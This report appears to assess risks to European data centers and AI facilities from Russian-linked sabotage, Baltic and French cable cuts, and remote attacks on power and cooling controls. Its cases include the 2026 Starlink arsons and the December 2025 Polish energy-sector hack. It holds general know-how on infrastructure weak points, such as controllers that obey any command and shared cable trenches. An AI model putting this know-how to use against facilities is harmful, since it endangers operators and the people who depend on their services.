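The public record suggests that Russia has not attacked a data center in Europe, but the evidence is thin. The detailed accounts of the November IISS study in The Insider, Reuters and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain* (2026) describe attacks on defense firms, transport, energy and Starlink equipment, but none mentions a data center. Germany closed a consulate over a drone that failed to explode, so if a European government had blamed Russia for burning a large data center, it seems unlikely that this would have gone unnoticed.

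The published statistics do not count data centers separately, so they cannot show whether the campaign has hit any. Of the roughly 90 incidents IISS counted in the year to September 2026, 28% were in the defense industry, 22% in transport and 7% in energy, which leaves about 39 in other sectors. CSIS sorts its attacks into transport (27%), government (27%), critical infrastructure (21%) and industry (21%), and puts fiber-optic cables in the same category as pipelines and the electricity grid. ACLED classifies incidents by what the attackers did, so a fire set at a data center would appear only as arson.

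The number of attacks on communications sites is just as unclear, because it depends on how incidents are grouped. In 2025, Sweden was investigating suspected sabotage of more than 30 telecommunications towers along its east coast. Counting each tower separately, rather than treating them all as one campaign, would add more than 30 incidents to a list, about as many as IISS recorded in all of Europe in 2024. Sweden had not attributed the suspected sabotage to Russia.

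A minor attack could also have escaped attention. Amazon first described the drone damage to its UAE data center as a "localized power issue", even though the country was under open bombardment. A European operator would have even less reason to mention Russia after a small fire in an outdoor equipment cabinet, and the police might never find out who set the fire.

The targets that Russia's proxies have attacked are a better guide to the danger than the lack of a known case. Most have a visible connection to Ukraine. In July 2025, for example, a British court convicted three men of burning a Ukraine-linked warehouse in London on behalf of Wagner. This pattern suggests that a modest data center that stores copies of Ukrainian state records or processes data for Ukraine's army is a more likely target than a huge AI cluster that trains a commercial chatbot. Russia already justifies its strikes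 in Kyiv by claiming that data centers handle military intelligence, and it could say the same of a data center in Poland or Germany.

A large AI facility could still attract an attack because it is famous, expensive and easy to find. But a proxy who wanted to be sure of getting paid would probably choose a target that is easier to attack.

### What Russia wants

Russia denies the whole campaign. After the British warning, its embassy in London said, "Russia has no plans, reasons or intentions to attack the UK." The foreign ministry's spokeswoman promised a response to Germany's measures over Leipzig, which she called anti-Russian. These denials are weak evidence, because Russia would issue them whether or not it was responsible. They also prevent anyone from learning the campaign's aims from official statements, whereas Russia's statements about the strikes on Kyiv do reveal their aims to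 some extent.

Most analysts believe that Russia wants to weaken support for Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, expects a campaign that tests NATO's limits, unsettles governments and erodes support for Kyiv without risking a direct war. According to IISS, Russia's immediate aim is to delay supplies to Ukraine, and its broader aim is to make the aid seem too costly. The locations of the incidents fit these aims, since Germany and Poland, which account for more than half of those in the latest year, are central to supplying Ukraine. In November one newspaper, Poland's Rzeczpospolita, reported that Russia had also planned a mass-casualty attack near the border with Kaliningrad and intended to blame Ukraine. If the report is correct, the plot would also have served to weaken support for Ukraine.

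If this is the aim, Russia has largely failed so far. Military aid continues, and European defense spending rose by 12.6% in 2025. Sabotage may even have helped persuade voters to pay for rearmament. Russia may still think the campaign is worth continuing because it costs little, and one attack at the right moment could yet divide governments already arguing about aid.

Others see the sabotage as preparation for a larger war. Riehle (2025), in *Lessons from History about Russian Sabotage*, argues that it is a return to Cold War practice, when the KGB collected information on critical infrastructure and planned operations to disable it. The security company Recorded Future (2026) expects Russia to escalate in Europe over the next two years, with drone incursions, cable damage and cyberattacks alongside sabotage. Suspicious events around the Baltic Sea, where Finland and Sweden have joined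 NATO, could be attempts to learn how the alliance would react.

The recorded attacks fit the first explanation better. A state saving its best options for a war would study power stations and communications sites quietly and avoid setting fires, since each fire loses it recruits and alerts defenders. Sabotage rose while the total including intelligence activity fell, which suggests that Russia wants results now. But the total is poor evidence against secret preparation, because it excludes undetected spying. ACLED's *Behind the lines* (2025) also finds that major acts of sabotage by Russia or Ukraine are rare and that minor ones are steady, which would be consistent with Russia holding its more serious plans in reserve.

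Both explanations may be true, since different services could be pursuing different aims with some of the same recruits. Poland's minister for the special services, Tomasz Siemoniak, links the campaign to the war in Ukraine but says peace there would not necessarily end it.

The two aims would put data centers at risk in different ways. If Russia mainly wants to reduce aid to Ukraine, it would probably target sites connected to that aid, and the likely damage is a fire that a well-run operator can contain. If it is preparing for a war with NATO, its agents may already be studying large data centers and their power supplies without attacking them, so an absence of attacks would not mean that the risk is low.

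## Attacks on Starlink equipment in Poland and Lithuania, autumn 2026

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Between 23 September and 18 October 2026, arsonists attacked Starlink equipment in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania. The Lithuanian attempt took place on the premises of a data center company. No other publicly known incident in Russia's suspected sabotage campaign has come as close to a data center in the EU.

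### What a ground station does

A Starlink customer's small dish, called a terminal, exchanges data with satellites passing overhead. A ground station, or gateway, connects the satellites to the rest of the internet, as RMF24's *ABW zatrzymała trzecią osobę ws. podpalenia stacji Starlink* explains. Its antennas follow the satellites, and fiber links it to other networks. Many of the satellites can also pass data to one another by laser, so if one station fails, SpaceX can send traffic through another, provided that it has spare capacity.

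The Polish station, in the village of Wola Krobowska about 40 kilometers south of Warsaw, is a fenced plot with about a dozen antennas, each roughly two meters across, according to Mediasat's *Fire hits Starlink ground station in Poland that serves Ukraine* (2026). Like a small data center, it has electronics that run around the clock, a power supply with a backup generator, and an internet connection. But it mostly passes data on rather than storing or processing it, so a fire there can interrupt service but is unlikely to destroy customers' records.

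Ukraine's forces rely on Starlink for battlefield communications and build receivers into many of their drones to help guide them, according to *Lithuania says attempted Starlink arson was Russia-linked sabotage*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Some of these drones strike Russian targets and others intercept Russian drones, so an outage could affect the fighting within minutes. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that losing a Starlink station could also disrupt civilian services such as cash machines.

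### The fire in Poland

Late on 23 September, the landowner called emergency services to report that the antennas were burning. Firefighters needed more than six hours to put the fire out, according to Infobae's *Detienen en Polonia a otro sospechoso por el sabotaje* (2026). The fire damaged the power equipment and the generator.

The effect on service seems to have been small. Euractiv's *Brand in polnischer Starlink-Station laut Minister „Sabotage“* (2026) reports that the station stayed in operation, while Bianet's *Dozens detained in raids across Turkey* says it resumed normal operations the next day, which implies a short break. Exatel, the state-owned telecoms company that runs the station, said its services were unaffected and its infrastructure undamaged, according to the Russian state outlet Украина.ру's *Польская прокуратура подозревает "российские спецслужбы" в поджоге станции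 Starlink* (2026). The claim of undamaged infrastructure is hard to reconcile with a burned generator, unless the generator belonged to someone else. The authorities have not said whether communications in Ukraine suffered, but a long outage would have been hard to hide because civilians across the region use the same network.

UNN's *A fire broke out at a Starlink facility in Poland* (2026) reported that investigators at first considered a short circuit as well as arson. A few hours after the fire, a police patrol checked the papers of two Turkish men nearby and let them go, because nobody had yet established that the fire was sabotage. By 25 September prosecutors were saying that camera footage pointed to arson, according to Babel's *Fire at “Starlink” station in Poland was arson*. Investigators took more than three months to explain the North Hyde substation fire, so the cameras probably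 saved a lot of time.

German police arrested the two men on 12 October in Nürtingen, near Stuttgart. By then a Ukrainian citizen had been in Polish custody for almost two weeks. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) accuses him of scouting the station and its security before the fire. Infobae reports that the arsonists hired him, but according to The Insider's *Lithuania reports attempted arson attack on Starlink equipment*, he worked separately from them and reported to a handler. If The Insider is right, someone above the arsonists planned the attack.

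Police in Germany also detained a 24-year-old Turkish woman, who they think drove the two men to Poland, and a man suspected of helping them. In early November they arrested another Turkish citizen and accused him of commissioning the arson from Germany. They found eight mobile phones and ammunition, according to *Starlink-Anschlag* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa.

Germany handed the two main suspects over to Poland on 3 December, according to Eska's *Mieli podpalić stację Starlink na Mazowszu. Niemiecki sąd postawił Polsce warunki* (2026). Polish prosecutors planned to charge them with sabotage on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, punishable by up to life in prison, according to RMF24's *Wiemy, kiedy Turcy podejrzani o podpalenie mazowieckiej stacji Starlink trafią do Polski*. German authorities date the fire to the night of 22 to 23 September, a day earlier than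 Polish authorities do. The Polish date is more likely to be right because it matches the emergency call and because, according to dpa, the night of 22 to 23 September was when the men were driven to Poland.

### The 85 arrests in Turkey

On 27 October Turkish police detained 85 people, 35 of them minors, in raids across 30 provinces targeting a criminal gang known as the Daltons. Turkey's justice minister later put the total at 87 and said police were looking for 13 more, according to Зеркало.az's *В Турции задержали 85 членов ОПГ, причастных к поджогам Starlink*.

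There is no sign that the 85 people arrested took part in the Polish fire, though many headlines tied the raids to it. Police suspected them of preparing attacks for the gang. According to Interia's *Gang łączony z sabotażem w Polsce. Tureckie służby przeprowadziły wielką obławę*, Turkish authorities announced in August, before the fire, that they had frozen the assets of 399 suspects in an investigation of the same gang. The number of arrests therefore reflects the size of the gang rather than that of the sabotage operation.

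The evidence linking the gang to the fire comes mainly from press reports. The German magazine Der Spiegel, citing several security services, wrote that the two Turkish suspects either belonged to the Daltons or had been hired by people connected to them. Interia also cites a warning from the news site Turkish Minute that membership is hard to establish because alliances shift and outsiders use the gang's name.

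Turkish investigators believe the gang's leader runs it from Russia. Russian police detained him in 2024, but Russia did not hand him over to Turkey. German security officials reportedly think Moscow protects him in return for services. That would give Russian intelligence a supplier of recruits, but it does not prove that Russia ordered this fire.

### Bulgaria and Lithuania

The second attack came on 9 October at a communications site near the village of Plana, south of Sofia. Bulgarian prosecutors say the fire destroyed three Starlink antennas, partly burned two and damaged three more, according to Fakti.bg's *Литва повдигна терористични обвинения за палежа на Starlink*. A member of parliament had earlier claimed that 11 of the site's 17 antennas had been set on fire. The prosecutors' count is probably more reliable because they had time to inspect the site.

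At about two in the morning on 18 October, attackers tried to burn Starlink equipment at a site in Vilnius that SpaceX rents from Delska, a Lithuanian data center company. They targeted satellite antennas and a control unit, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania foils arson attack on Starlink equipment, suspects Russian involvement*. Nobody has suggested that they meant to attack Delska's servers.

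Lithuania's security services had warned the company of a possible attack, and it had stepped up security. Jauns.lv's *Lietuvā aizdomās par “Starlink” iekārtu aizdedzināšanas mēģinājumu tur divus Vācijas pilsoņus* reports that the attackers lit a fire, but a guard quickly put it out. The damage was minor and the antennas kept working.

On 23 October German police arrested two 19-year-old men from the Duisburg area at Bulgaria's request. Both are German citizens; one also has Turkish citizenship and the other Serbian. Bulgaria accuses them of arson at Plana. Lithuanian prosecutors suspect them of the attack in Vilnius, of forming and joining a terrorist group, and of entering the country for terrorist purposes.

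Lithuanian police say the men had no ties to Lithuania, arrived the day before the attack and left immediately afterward. A senior officer, Saulius Briginas, said they were connected to the Polish fire but had not set it themselves, according to tv3.lt's *Žinia iš policijos dėl išpuolio prieš „Starlink“ įrangą Lietuvoje*. Police have not published their evidence for that connection, and without it the Polish case and the other two could be the work of separate groups.

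### Who ordered the attacks

| | Poland | Bulgaria | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 September | 9 October | 18 October |
| Damage | Power equipment and generator | Eight antennas burned or damaged | Minor |
| What prosecutors allege | Sabotage for a foreign intelligence service | Arson | Terrorism |
| What officials say about Russia | Russian intelligence was behind it | No public accusation in the reports on the case | Russia was behind it, but no particular service named |
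| What the press reports | A confidential German finding blames Russian intelligence | The same finding | The same finding |

The day after the fire, Gawkowski said Russian involvement had not been established. On 12 October, when the two Turkish men were arrested, the minister for the special services, Tomasz Siemoniak, said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible, according to UNN's *Poland accused Russia of setting fire to a Starlink station*. Four days later, the ABW still described Russian involvement as a suspicion.

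Prosecutors in Stuttgart also allege that the two men acted for Russian intelligence. Rzeczpospolita's *Mają należeć do gangu Daltonów* (2026) reported that a Stuttgart court repeated the allegation when it approved their extradition. The court's repetition adds little to the evidence, because a court ruling on a European arrest warrant decides whether the handover is lawful, not whether the suspects are guilty. The authorities have published a series of links from the arsonists to a man in Germany, but they have not published the evidence that connects him to Russia.

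According to The Kyiv Independent's *German intelligence links Starlink sabotage attacks across Europe to Russia, media reports*, the German newspaper Bild cited a confidential document in which Germany's domestic intelligence agency concluded that people associated with the Daltons had carried out all three attacks for Russian intelligence. They were allegedly paid and took directions from a coordinator in Russia. The agency has not published the document, so outsiders cannot judge its evidence.

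Within hours of the attack in Lithuania, and before the arrests, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the country's National Crisis Management Center, called it part of a Russian attempt to disrupt Starlink and said, "Ukraine is the target." The government had warned the company beforehand, so it may have had intelligence that it did not share. It may also have inferred Russian involvement from the two earlier attacks. The findings that police presented on 29 October did not establish that Moscow was directly responsible, according to Mediafax's *Doi bărbați, arestați în Germania pentru tentativa de incendiere a echipamentelor Starlink*.

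In January 2026, Lithuanian police and prosecutors blamed the GRU for attempts in 2024 to burn a factory that supplies radio scanners to Ukraine's army, according to Antena 3's *România a fost ținta GRU rusesc*. That attribution took well over a year, so it is not surprising that no service has been named in the Starlink case after a few weeks.

Newsbeast's *Δύο Τούρκοι συνελήφθησαν στη Γερμανία για τη φωτιά σε σταθμό Starlink* (2026) reports that Russia rejects the accusations as baseless and blames "anti-Russian hysteria". Still, Russia most likely ordered the attacks. The attackers hit three sites of the same network in less than four weeks, and it is hard to think of anyone else who would gain as much from paying for that. In 2024, three men burned a London warehouse that also held Starlink equipment for Ukraine, and British prosecutors said Russian intelligence had planned that attack.

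Poland, Germany, Lithuania and Bulgaria are setting up a joint team to find out whether one group carried out the attacks and who hired it. In early December investigators were still looking at the same three sites, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Podpalenie stacji Starlink. Polska chce ściągnąć kolejnego podejrzanego Turka* (2026), and there were no reports of a fourth attack.

### From ground stations to data centers

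If Russia ordered these attacks, it was willing to have civilian communications sites in NATO countries burned because Ukraine's army used them. It could have the same reason to attack a data center in Poland that processes video from Ukrainian drones. The suspects lived in Germany and could drive to their targets, so distance from Russia would not protect such a data center much.

The Vilnius case shows that one tenant of a data center can put the others at risk. Arsonists attacked Delska because of one tenant's antennas, but the company also housed servers for customers who had nothing to do with Starlink. A firm that rents a hall for its AI chips could be exposed in the same way, even if Russia has no interest in its work.

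The clearest difference between the sites is that the one in Vilnius had a guard, who put the fire out. In Poland the landowner raised the alarm after the fire had taken hold. The guard's success is only one case and followed a specific warning, but it suggests that large data centers are better protected, since they usually have guards and technicians on site day and night. They are also much bigger than a plot with a dozen antennas, so a similar outdoor fire would probably damage only a small part of the site. None of the attackers is reported to have entered a server building, where a fire could do far more harm.

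Starlink can also cope with losing a ground station more easily than an AI developer can with losing a training cluster, which is much harder to replace. An attack on a large AI facility is therefore less likely to succeed than one on a ground station, but would harm the owner more if it did.

Most AI facilities also have a much weaker link to the war than Starlink, which carries Ukrainian military communications every day. A data center that runs a trained AI model for Ukraine's army would be an exception, but its operator could prepare a second site to take over the work, and an arsonist would then have to disable both to interrupt it.

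## Cut cables at sea and on land

The fiber routes that connect data centers to their users are too long to guard. Ships' anchors have repeatedly damaged cables in the Baltic Sea since 2023, and unidentified people cut land cables in France in 2022 and 2024. Few users lost their connection for long in any of these cases.

### How data gets around a cut

A fiber cable carries data as pulses of light. When it breaks, the equipment at each end stops receiving light and usually detects the fault within a fraction of a second. Routers, the machines that pass data from one link to the next, then switch to another path inside the same network. They also send neighboring networks an updated list of the destinations they can still reach, and those networks change their own routes. The whole process is automatic and takes seconds, or at worst a few minutes.

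The new path is often longer. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a detour of 1,000 kilometers adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone reading a website would not notice the delay. Congestion is a bigger problem, because the remaining cables may not have enough capacity for all the traffic.

A place goes completely offline only if its last route fails before engineers have repaired the others. This happens most easily on islands. In October 2022 Shetland, north of Scotland, lost most of its phone and internet service when a second cable failed about a week after the first, probably because of fishing boats. A data center near a big city usually has many more routes, but two carriers' cables sometimes lie in the same trench, where one careless digger can cut both.

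Engineers locate a break in an undersea cable by timing how long light takes to reflect back from it. A ship then lifts the two ends, and its crew splices in a new piece. This work takes a few days, but the ship may first have to finish another job or wait for calm weather.

### Four ships in the Baltic

| Ship and date | Damage | Repair | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and several data cables | About six months for the pipeline, much less for the cables | Hong Kong charged the captain in 2025 |
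| Yi Peng 3, November 2024 | Two data cables | Under two weeks | No known charges |
| Eagle S, December 2024 | One power cable and four data cables | About six months for the power cable, much less for the data cables | An appeal court revived the case in August 2026 |
| Fitburg, December 2025 | Two data cables | Surveys and repairs cost about €1.9 million | A court jailed two officers in November 2026; the captain is appealing |

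The Newnew Polar Bear, a Hong Kong-flagged container ship, broke the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia and damaged data cables from Estonia to Finland and Sweden. Finland found another source of gas, and internet users noticed little. By the time investigators recovered an anchor from the seabed, the ship had left the Baltic and sailed up the Norwegian coast toward the Russian port of Arkhangelsk. According to press reports in August 2024, a Chinese inquiry accepted that the ship broke the pipeline but blamed a storm.

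In November 2024 two cables failed within about a day of each other. One ran from Lithuania to the Swedish island of Gotland and carried about a third of Lithuania's internet capacity, according to the operator Telia. The other, C-Lion1, links Finland with Germany. Traffic moved to other routes, and most customers stayed online. The Chinese bulk carrier Yi Peng 3 had crossed both cables at about the times they failed. It then anchored for a month between Denmark and Sweden, outside their territorial waters. China let officials from the affected countries watch its own inspection of the ship but did not let the Swedish prosecutor investigate on board, and the ship left. Sweden's accident investigators later said they could not establish whether the crew had dragged the anchor on purpose.

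On Christmas Day 2024, the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers and damaged five cables. They included C-Lion1, which engineers had repaired only a month earlier, and Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Neither country suffered a blackout or lost internet access. Estlink 2's owners are claiming about €105 million from three of the ship's officers, €55.3 million of it for repairs and the rest for lost income (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

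The Fitburg, a cargo ship sailing from St Petersburg to Israel, damaged cables owned by the telecoms companies Elisa and Arelion on 31 December 2025. Elisa noticed a fault at around five in the morning and kept its service running over other cables, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Detains General Cargo Ship Suspected of Damaging Subsea Cables* (2025). The Finnish coast guard found the ship the same day with its anchor chain still down. The authorities said that "Internet use is not dependent on a single cable" (Schuler, 2026, *Finland Says Ship Dragged Anchor for ‘Tens of Kilometers’*).

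Finland clearly became faster at catching ships between 2023 and 2025. Its courts took longer to decide whether it could punish anyone.

### Who may prosecute a ship's crew

A country's territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from its coast. In the exclusive economic zone beyond it, the country controls fishing and seabed resources but has much less power over foreign ships. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship in this zone is mainly subject to the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Article 97 of the convention allows only the flag state or the home country of the accused to prosecute crew members after a collision or another "incident of navigation".

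The Eagle S damaged all five cables in Finland's economic zone. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court ruled that this was an incident of navigation and dismissed the case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). The court attributed the damage to negligence, ABC Color's *Tribunal de apelación de Finlandia ordena reabrir el juicio contra el petrolero* (2026) reports. That left the matter to the Cook Islands, Georgia and India, none of which had lost a cable. According to Martin, Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, said the judgment meant that ships whose flag state does not care could go on breaking cables and "no one can do anything about it".

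On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned most of that decision. It held that the alleged offense counted as committed in Finland because it had affected Finland's power and telecommunications supply. It accepted that the anchor might at first have dropped by accident, in which case Finland could not have prosecuted the crew for the first broken cable. But when the authorities contacted the ship that afternoon, the crew falsely said that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then sailed on for more than three hours and broke four more cables. The court ruled that this could no longer count as an accident under the convention.

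On this reasoning, Article 97 could still protect a crew that breaks a single cable before anyone radios the ship, but not a crew that lies when called and sails on. Coast guards therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to radio a suspicious ship at once.

The ruling sent the case back to the District Court, but the three officers have left Finland. They and the shipping company have asked Finland's Supreme Court for permission to appeal, and in late October it had not yet decided, according to LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026). (The operation and investigation cost the police about €1.4 million; the 14 million in that headline is a mistake.)

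In the Fitburg case, by contrast, the District Court sentenced the Russian captain on 5 November 2026 to three years and six months in prison and the Azerbaijani bosun, who was in charge of the deck crew, to two years and ten months. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) reports that they must also pay about €1.9 million in damages. The criminal law professor Kimmo Nuotio says in Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026) that cases like this have rarely reached a national court.

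The court based its jurisdiction on a finding that the two men had committed intentional offenses with consequences in Finland. If the higher court finds on appeal that they were only careless, it could overturn the conviction and also rule that Finland had no right to try them.

Even a final victory for the prosecutors would not help against a ship like the Yi Peng 3. Finland was able to detain the Eagle S because the crew followed instructions to enter Finnish waters. A captain who stays outside those waters, and whose flag state refuses to cooperate, may never be tried.

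### Sabotage or accident

People suspected Russia because the ships were sailing to or from Russian ports, or had recently used them, and because the breaks came close together while European countries were arming Ukraine. TRT World's *Why NATO is deploying on the Baltic Sea* counts at least 11 damaged cables between October 2023 and January 2025.

Damage to cables is also routine, however. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that 150 to 200 faults occur worldwide in a normal year, most of them caused by fishing gear and anchors. With about 1.3 million kilometers of undersea fiber in the world, that is roughly one fault a year for every 6,500 to 8,700 kilometers. At this rate C-Lion1, which is 1,173 kilometers long, should fail about once every six or seven years, but it failed twice in less than six weeks.

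The worldwide average is a poor baseline for the Baltic because it includes deep-ocean cables that no anchor can reach. The Baltic is shallow and crowded, so its normal rate must be higher, though nobody has published a reliable figure. Counting cables also exaggerates the number of events, because the Eagle S alone accounts for five of the 11. Investigators suspected four ships of causing nearly all the damage. One of them, the Vezhen, damaged a cable between Latvia and Gotland in January 2025. Swedish prosecutors concluded within days that bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship were to blame.

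Most intelligence officials who have spoken about the breaks consider them accidents. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that American and European services agreed they had found no sign of captains dragging anchors on purpose or on Moscow's orders. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site Telegraf.news, their evidence included intercepted communications, but one European official spoke of evidence to the contrary. Neither side's evidence is public.

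Andres Vosman, a former deputy head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, blames the cable breaks on heavier traffic to Russia, badly maintained ships with poor crews, and the growing number of cables. He also argues that Russia needs a calm Baltic for its exports. ERR News' *Former Estonian intelligence official* reports that Baltika, a cable owned by the Russian company Rostelecom, has been cut twice by anchors or other causes, once at the same time as the Newnew Polar Bear broke the pipeline. Russia might accept some damage to its own side as cover for sabotage, but that would be an odd way to start a campaign.

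Lithuania's intelligence services went further in March 2026 and said that the incidents of 2023 to 2025 were unintentional, according to the Latvian site BB.lv. But the head of one of the services admitted that his service had not investigated the incidents and that he did not know how the investigators had reached their conclusion, so his statement provides little independent confirmation.

Eight months later the Finnish court found that the Fitburg's officers had acted intentionally. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* reports that the ship had left St Petersburg with its anchor raised and the securing mechanism in working order. It then dragged the chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometers, across nine cables and a gas pipeline. The court found damage to only two cables and a danger to the rest, although an earlier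 report on the trial described damage to eight cables and pipelines. The bosun helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the authorities first called.

The defendants say they believed the anchor was secure and that ice on the deck made the controls hard to reach, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*. The court concluded that they must have known the anchor was dragging. It did not settle whether the anchor fell or was lowered, but found that this happened before the ship left Russian waters, according to Perälä (2026) in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*.

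The verdict and the intelligence assessments can be reconciled. A crew can lose an anchor by accident, realize what has happened and keep going, perhaps to avoid a delay or an inspection. That would be a deliberate crime, but it would not require an order from Moscow, and the public accounts of the verdict contain no finding that there was one. On the available evidence, most of the Baltic breaks were probably accidents made worse by reckless crews. The Fitburg is the most likely exception, because the trail on the seabed began so close to Russia.

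Hindustan Times' *A rash of Baltic cable-cutting raises fears of sabotage* lists six cases of damage or disruption in six days around New Year 2026. Estonia's justice ministry attributed some of them to storms. On 2 January a cable between Latvia and Lithuania broke off the port of Liepāja. Latvian police boarded one of four ships that had crossed it that day and found nothing incriminating.

None of this rules out a Russian plan to cut cables. In September 2026 NATO allies said they had foiled a Russian plot to sabotage undersea cables, according to The Irish Times' *Nato allies say they foiled Russian subsea cable sabotage plot* (2026). If they are right, Russia is interested in cutting cables, whether or not it had anything to do with the anchors.

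### The cuts in France

When cables are damaged at sea, investigators often know which ship did it but disagree about what the crew intended. The cables in France were obviously cut on purpose, but the culprits are unknown.

Before dawn on 27 April 2022, people cut long-distance fiber cables at several places in the Paris region. The cables ran toward Lille, Lyon, Strasbourg and other parts of the country. Customers of Free, SFR and some smaller providers in several cities had slow connections or none at all until engineers restored most service later that day. Cutting separate routes in one night requires planning and knowledge of where the cables are. Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation and brought in the domestic intelligence service.

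Cables in France were cut again on the night of 28 to 29 July 2024, during the Paris Olympics. This time the damage was in several departments, mostly far from the capital. Some customers lost service, but operators rerouted much of the traffic and the Games carried on. Arsonists had disrupted France's high-speed railways three days earlier. The authorities have not publicly established a connection between the two attacks, though many people assumed there was one.

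Suspicion has fallen on far-left activists, former telecoms workers and, because of the war in Ukraine, Russia. Inside knowledge would explain the choice of cables in 2022, but maps and patient observation might have been enough. Nobody is publicly known to have been convicted of either set of cuts, and it is unclear whether the same people were responsible for both. The cuts should therefore be classed as suspected sabotage and not attributed to Russia.

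The French cuts show the danger to a data center better than the Baltic breaks do. An anchor damages cables between countries, but there are usually alternative routes on land or elsewhere on the seabed. People who cut several land routes on the same night can leave a city or site without a working backup, at least for some hours. Land cables are quicker to repair, though, because engineers can drive to the break.

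### What a cut would do to an AI facility

A training run that has its data on site can continue without outside connections, but the operator can no longer copy its checkpoints to another location. How much this matters depends on the size of the checkpoints and how many links survive. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 14 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter. A single link of 100 gigabits per second can move that in about 19 minutes, so an operator with one working link can keep its distant copy almost up to date. If every link fails for a day, the newest copy elsewhere will be a day old, but the company loses that day's work only if the site is also destroyed before the connection returns. This would be very unlikely in peacetime, but an enemy could attack both the cables and the building.

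A training run spread over several sites is more vulnerable to cable cuts, because rerouting its data over ordinary lines may be too slow for its chips. A cut could then pause the run until the operator repaired the cable or resumed with fewer sites.

A service that answers users needs outside connections constantly but may not need much capacity. If each written answer takes up 100 kilobytes, including everything the software adds to the text, a link of 10 gigabits per second could carry about 12,500 answers per second. An extra 10 milliseconds of delay would make no difference, since the model takes far longer to write the answer. A chatbot should therefore cope with a damaged network better than video calls do.

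If every route to a data center fails, the operator has to send users' requests to another site that has the same model and enough spare chips. A large provider can often do this within minutes. A hospital or ministry that runs its own model in one building, perhaps because the law requires its data to stay there, would have to wait for repairs.

AI companies increasingly choose data center sites for their power supply, and a remote site with plenty of electricity may have few fiber routes. Adding routes would help, provided that the owner checks the route maps as well as the contracts, because two carriers' cables can share a trench for the last few kilometers.

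## Remote attacks on power and cooling controls

An intruder in a data center's building-control system could stop its machines from another country, whereas a cut cable leaves them running but unreachable. Hackers did this kind of remote damage to Polish energy sites in December 2025 and to refrigerators in hundreds of European shops in the autumn of 2026. No data center is publicly known to have suffered such an attack, but data centers rely on similar controls.

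### How software can cause physical damage

A cooling controller is a small computer that reads a temperature sensor and adjusts fans, pumps or valves to hold a target temperature. Similar devices switch electrical equipment and manage backup batteries. Staff usually supervise many controllers from one screen, and outside contractors often connect remotely to maintain them.

Many controllers carry out any correctly formatted instruction, whoever sent it. An intruder may be able to change a setting to a harmful value, switch equipment off or erase the software that runs it. American agencies have warned that attackers could also hide a refrigeration system's current temperature from operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. Staff would then notice the problem only after something had spoiled or failed.

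The damage from a remote attack depends largely on which safeguards the software cannot override. A separate safety switch that cuts the power at a fixed temperature still works when the controller gets a bad instruction, but many of the refrigerators evidently had no such cutoff. A technician on site can also run some equipment by hand.

Researchers have found serious flaws in data center equipment. In 2019 a team from the security company McAfee took over a building controller in a laboratory, along with every kind of device it could manage (Computer Weekly, *McAfee warns of serious security flaw in building controller*). Such controllers regulate server room temperature, among other things. In June 2026 the security company Claroty reported flaws in widely used backup power and air-conditioning equipment (SC Media, *New research reveals physical system vulnerabilities in data centers*).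 Both findings show what is technically possible, but an intruder would first have to reach the controller, which careful operators keep on a separate network.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, hackers attacked wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer attacks, found that the aim was purely destructive and compared the attacks to arson. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* described most of them in January 2026. The attack on the smaller heat and power plant took more than three months to investigate and became public only in August, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

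| Target | What the attackers did | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled control and communication devices in the substations that connect the farms to the grid | The farms kept generating, but grid companies could not monitor or control them remotely |
| Large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers | Tried to erase the plant's data, but security software stopped them | None |
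| Smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people | Stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system | A short stoppage at the plant, but customers kept their heat and electricity |

At the farms, the attackers disabled devices that pass on readings and commands, but supply continued because a wind turbine can generate power without them. The attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well, though CERT Polska says the grid would have stayed stable even without all 30 farms. At the large plant, supply continued because the final attack failed, although the intruders may have been in the network since March.

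The smaller plant came closest to a real interruption. The attackers got in through a hacked wind farm and spent a week studying the network. The turbine stopped at about 7 a.m. on 29 December. Half an hour later, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups, although the attackers stayed in the network until after 10 a.m. The backups kept the outage short, but the resets erased records that the investigators wanted.

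The plant at first blamed its contractor, whose engineers were doing maintenance that day, and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the other attacks. Otherwise, the stoppage might have been recorded as a maintenance error.

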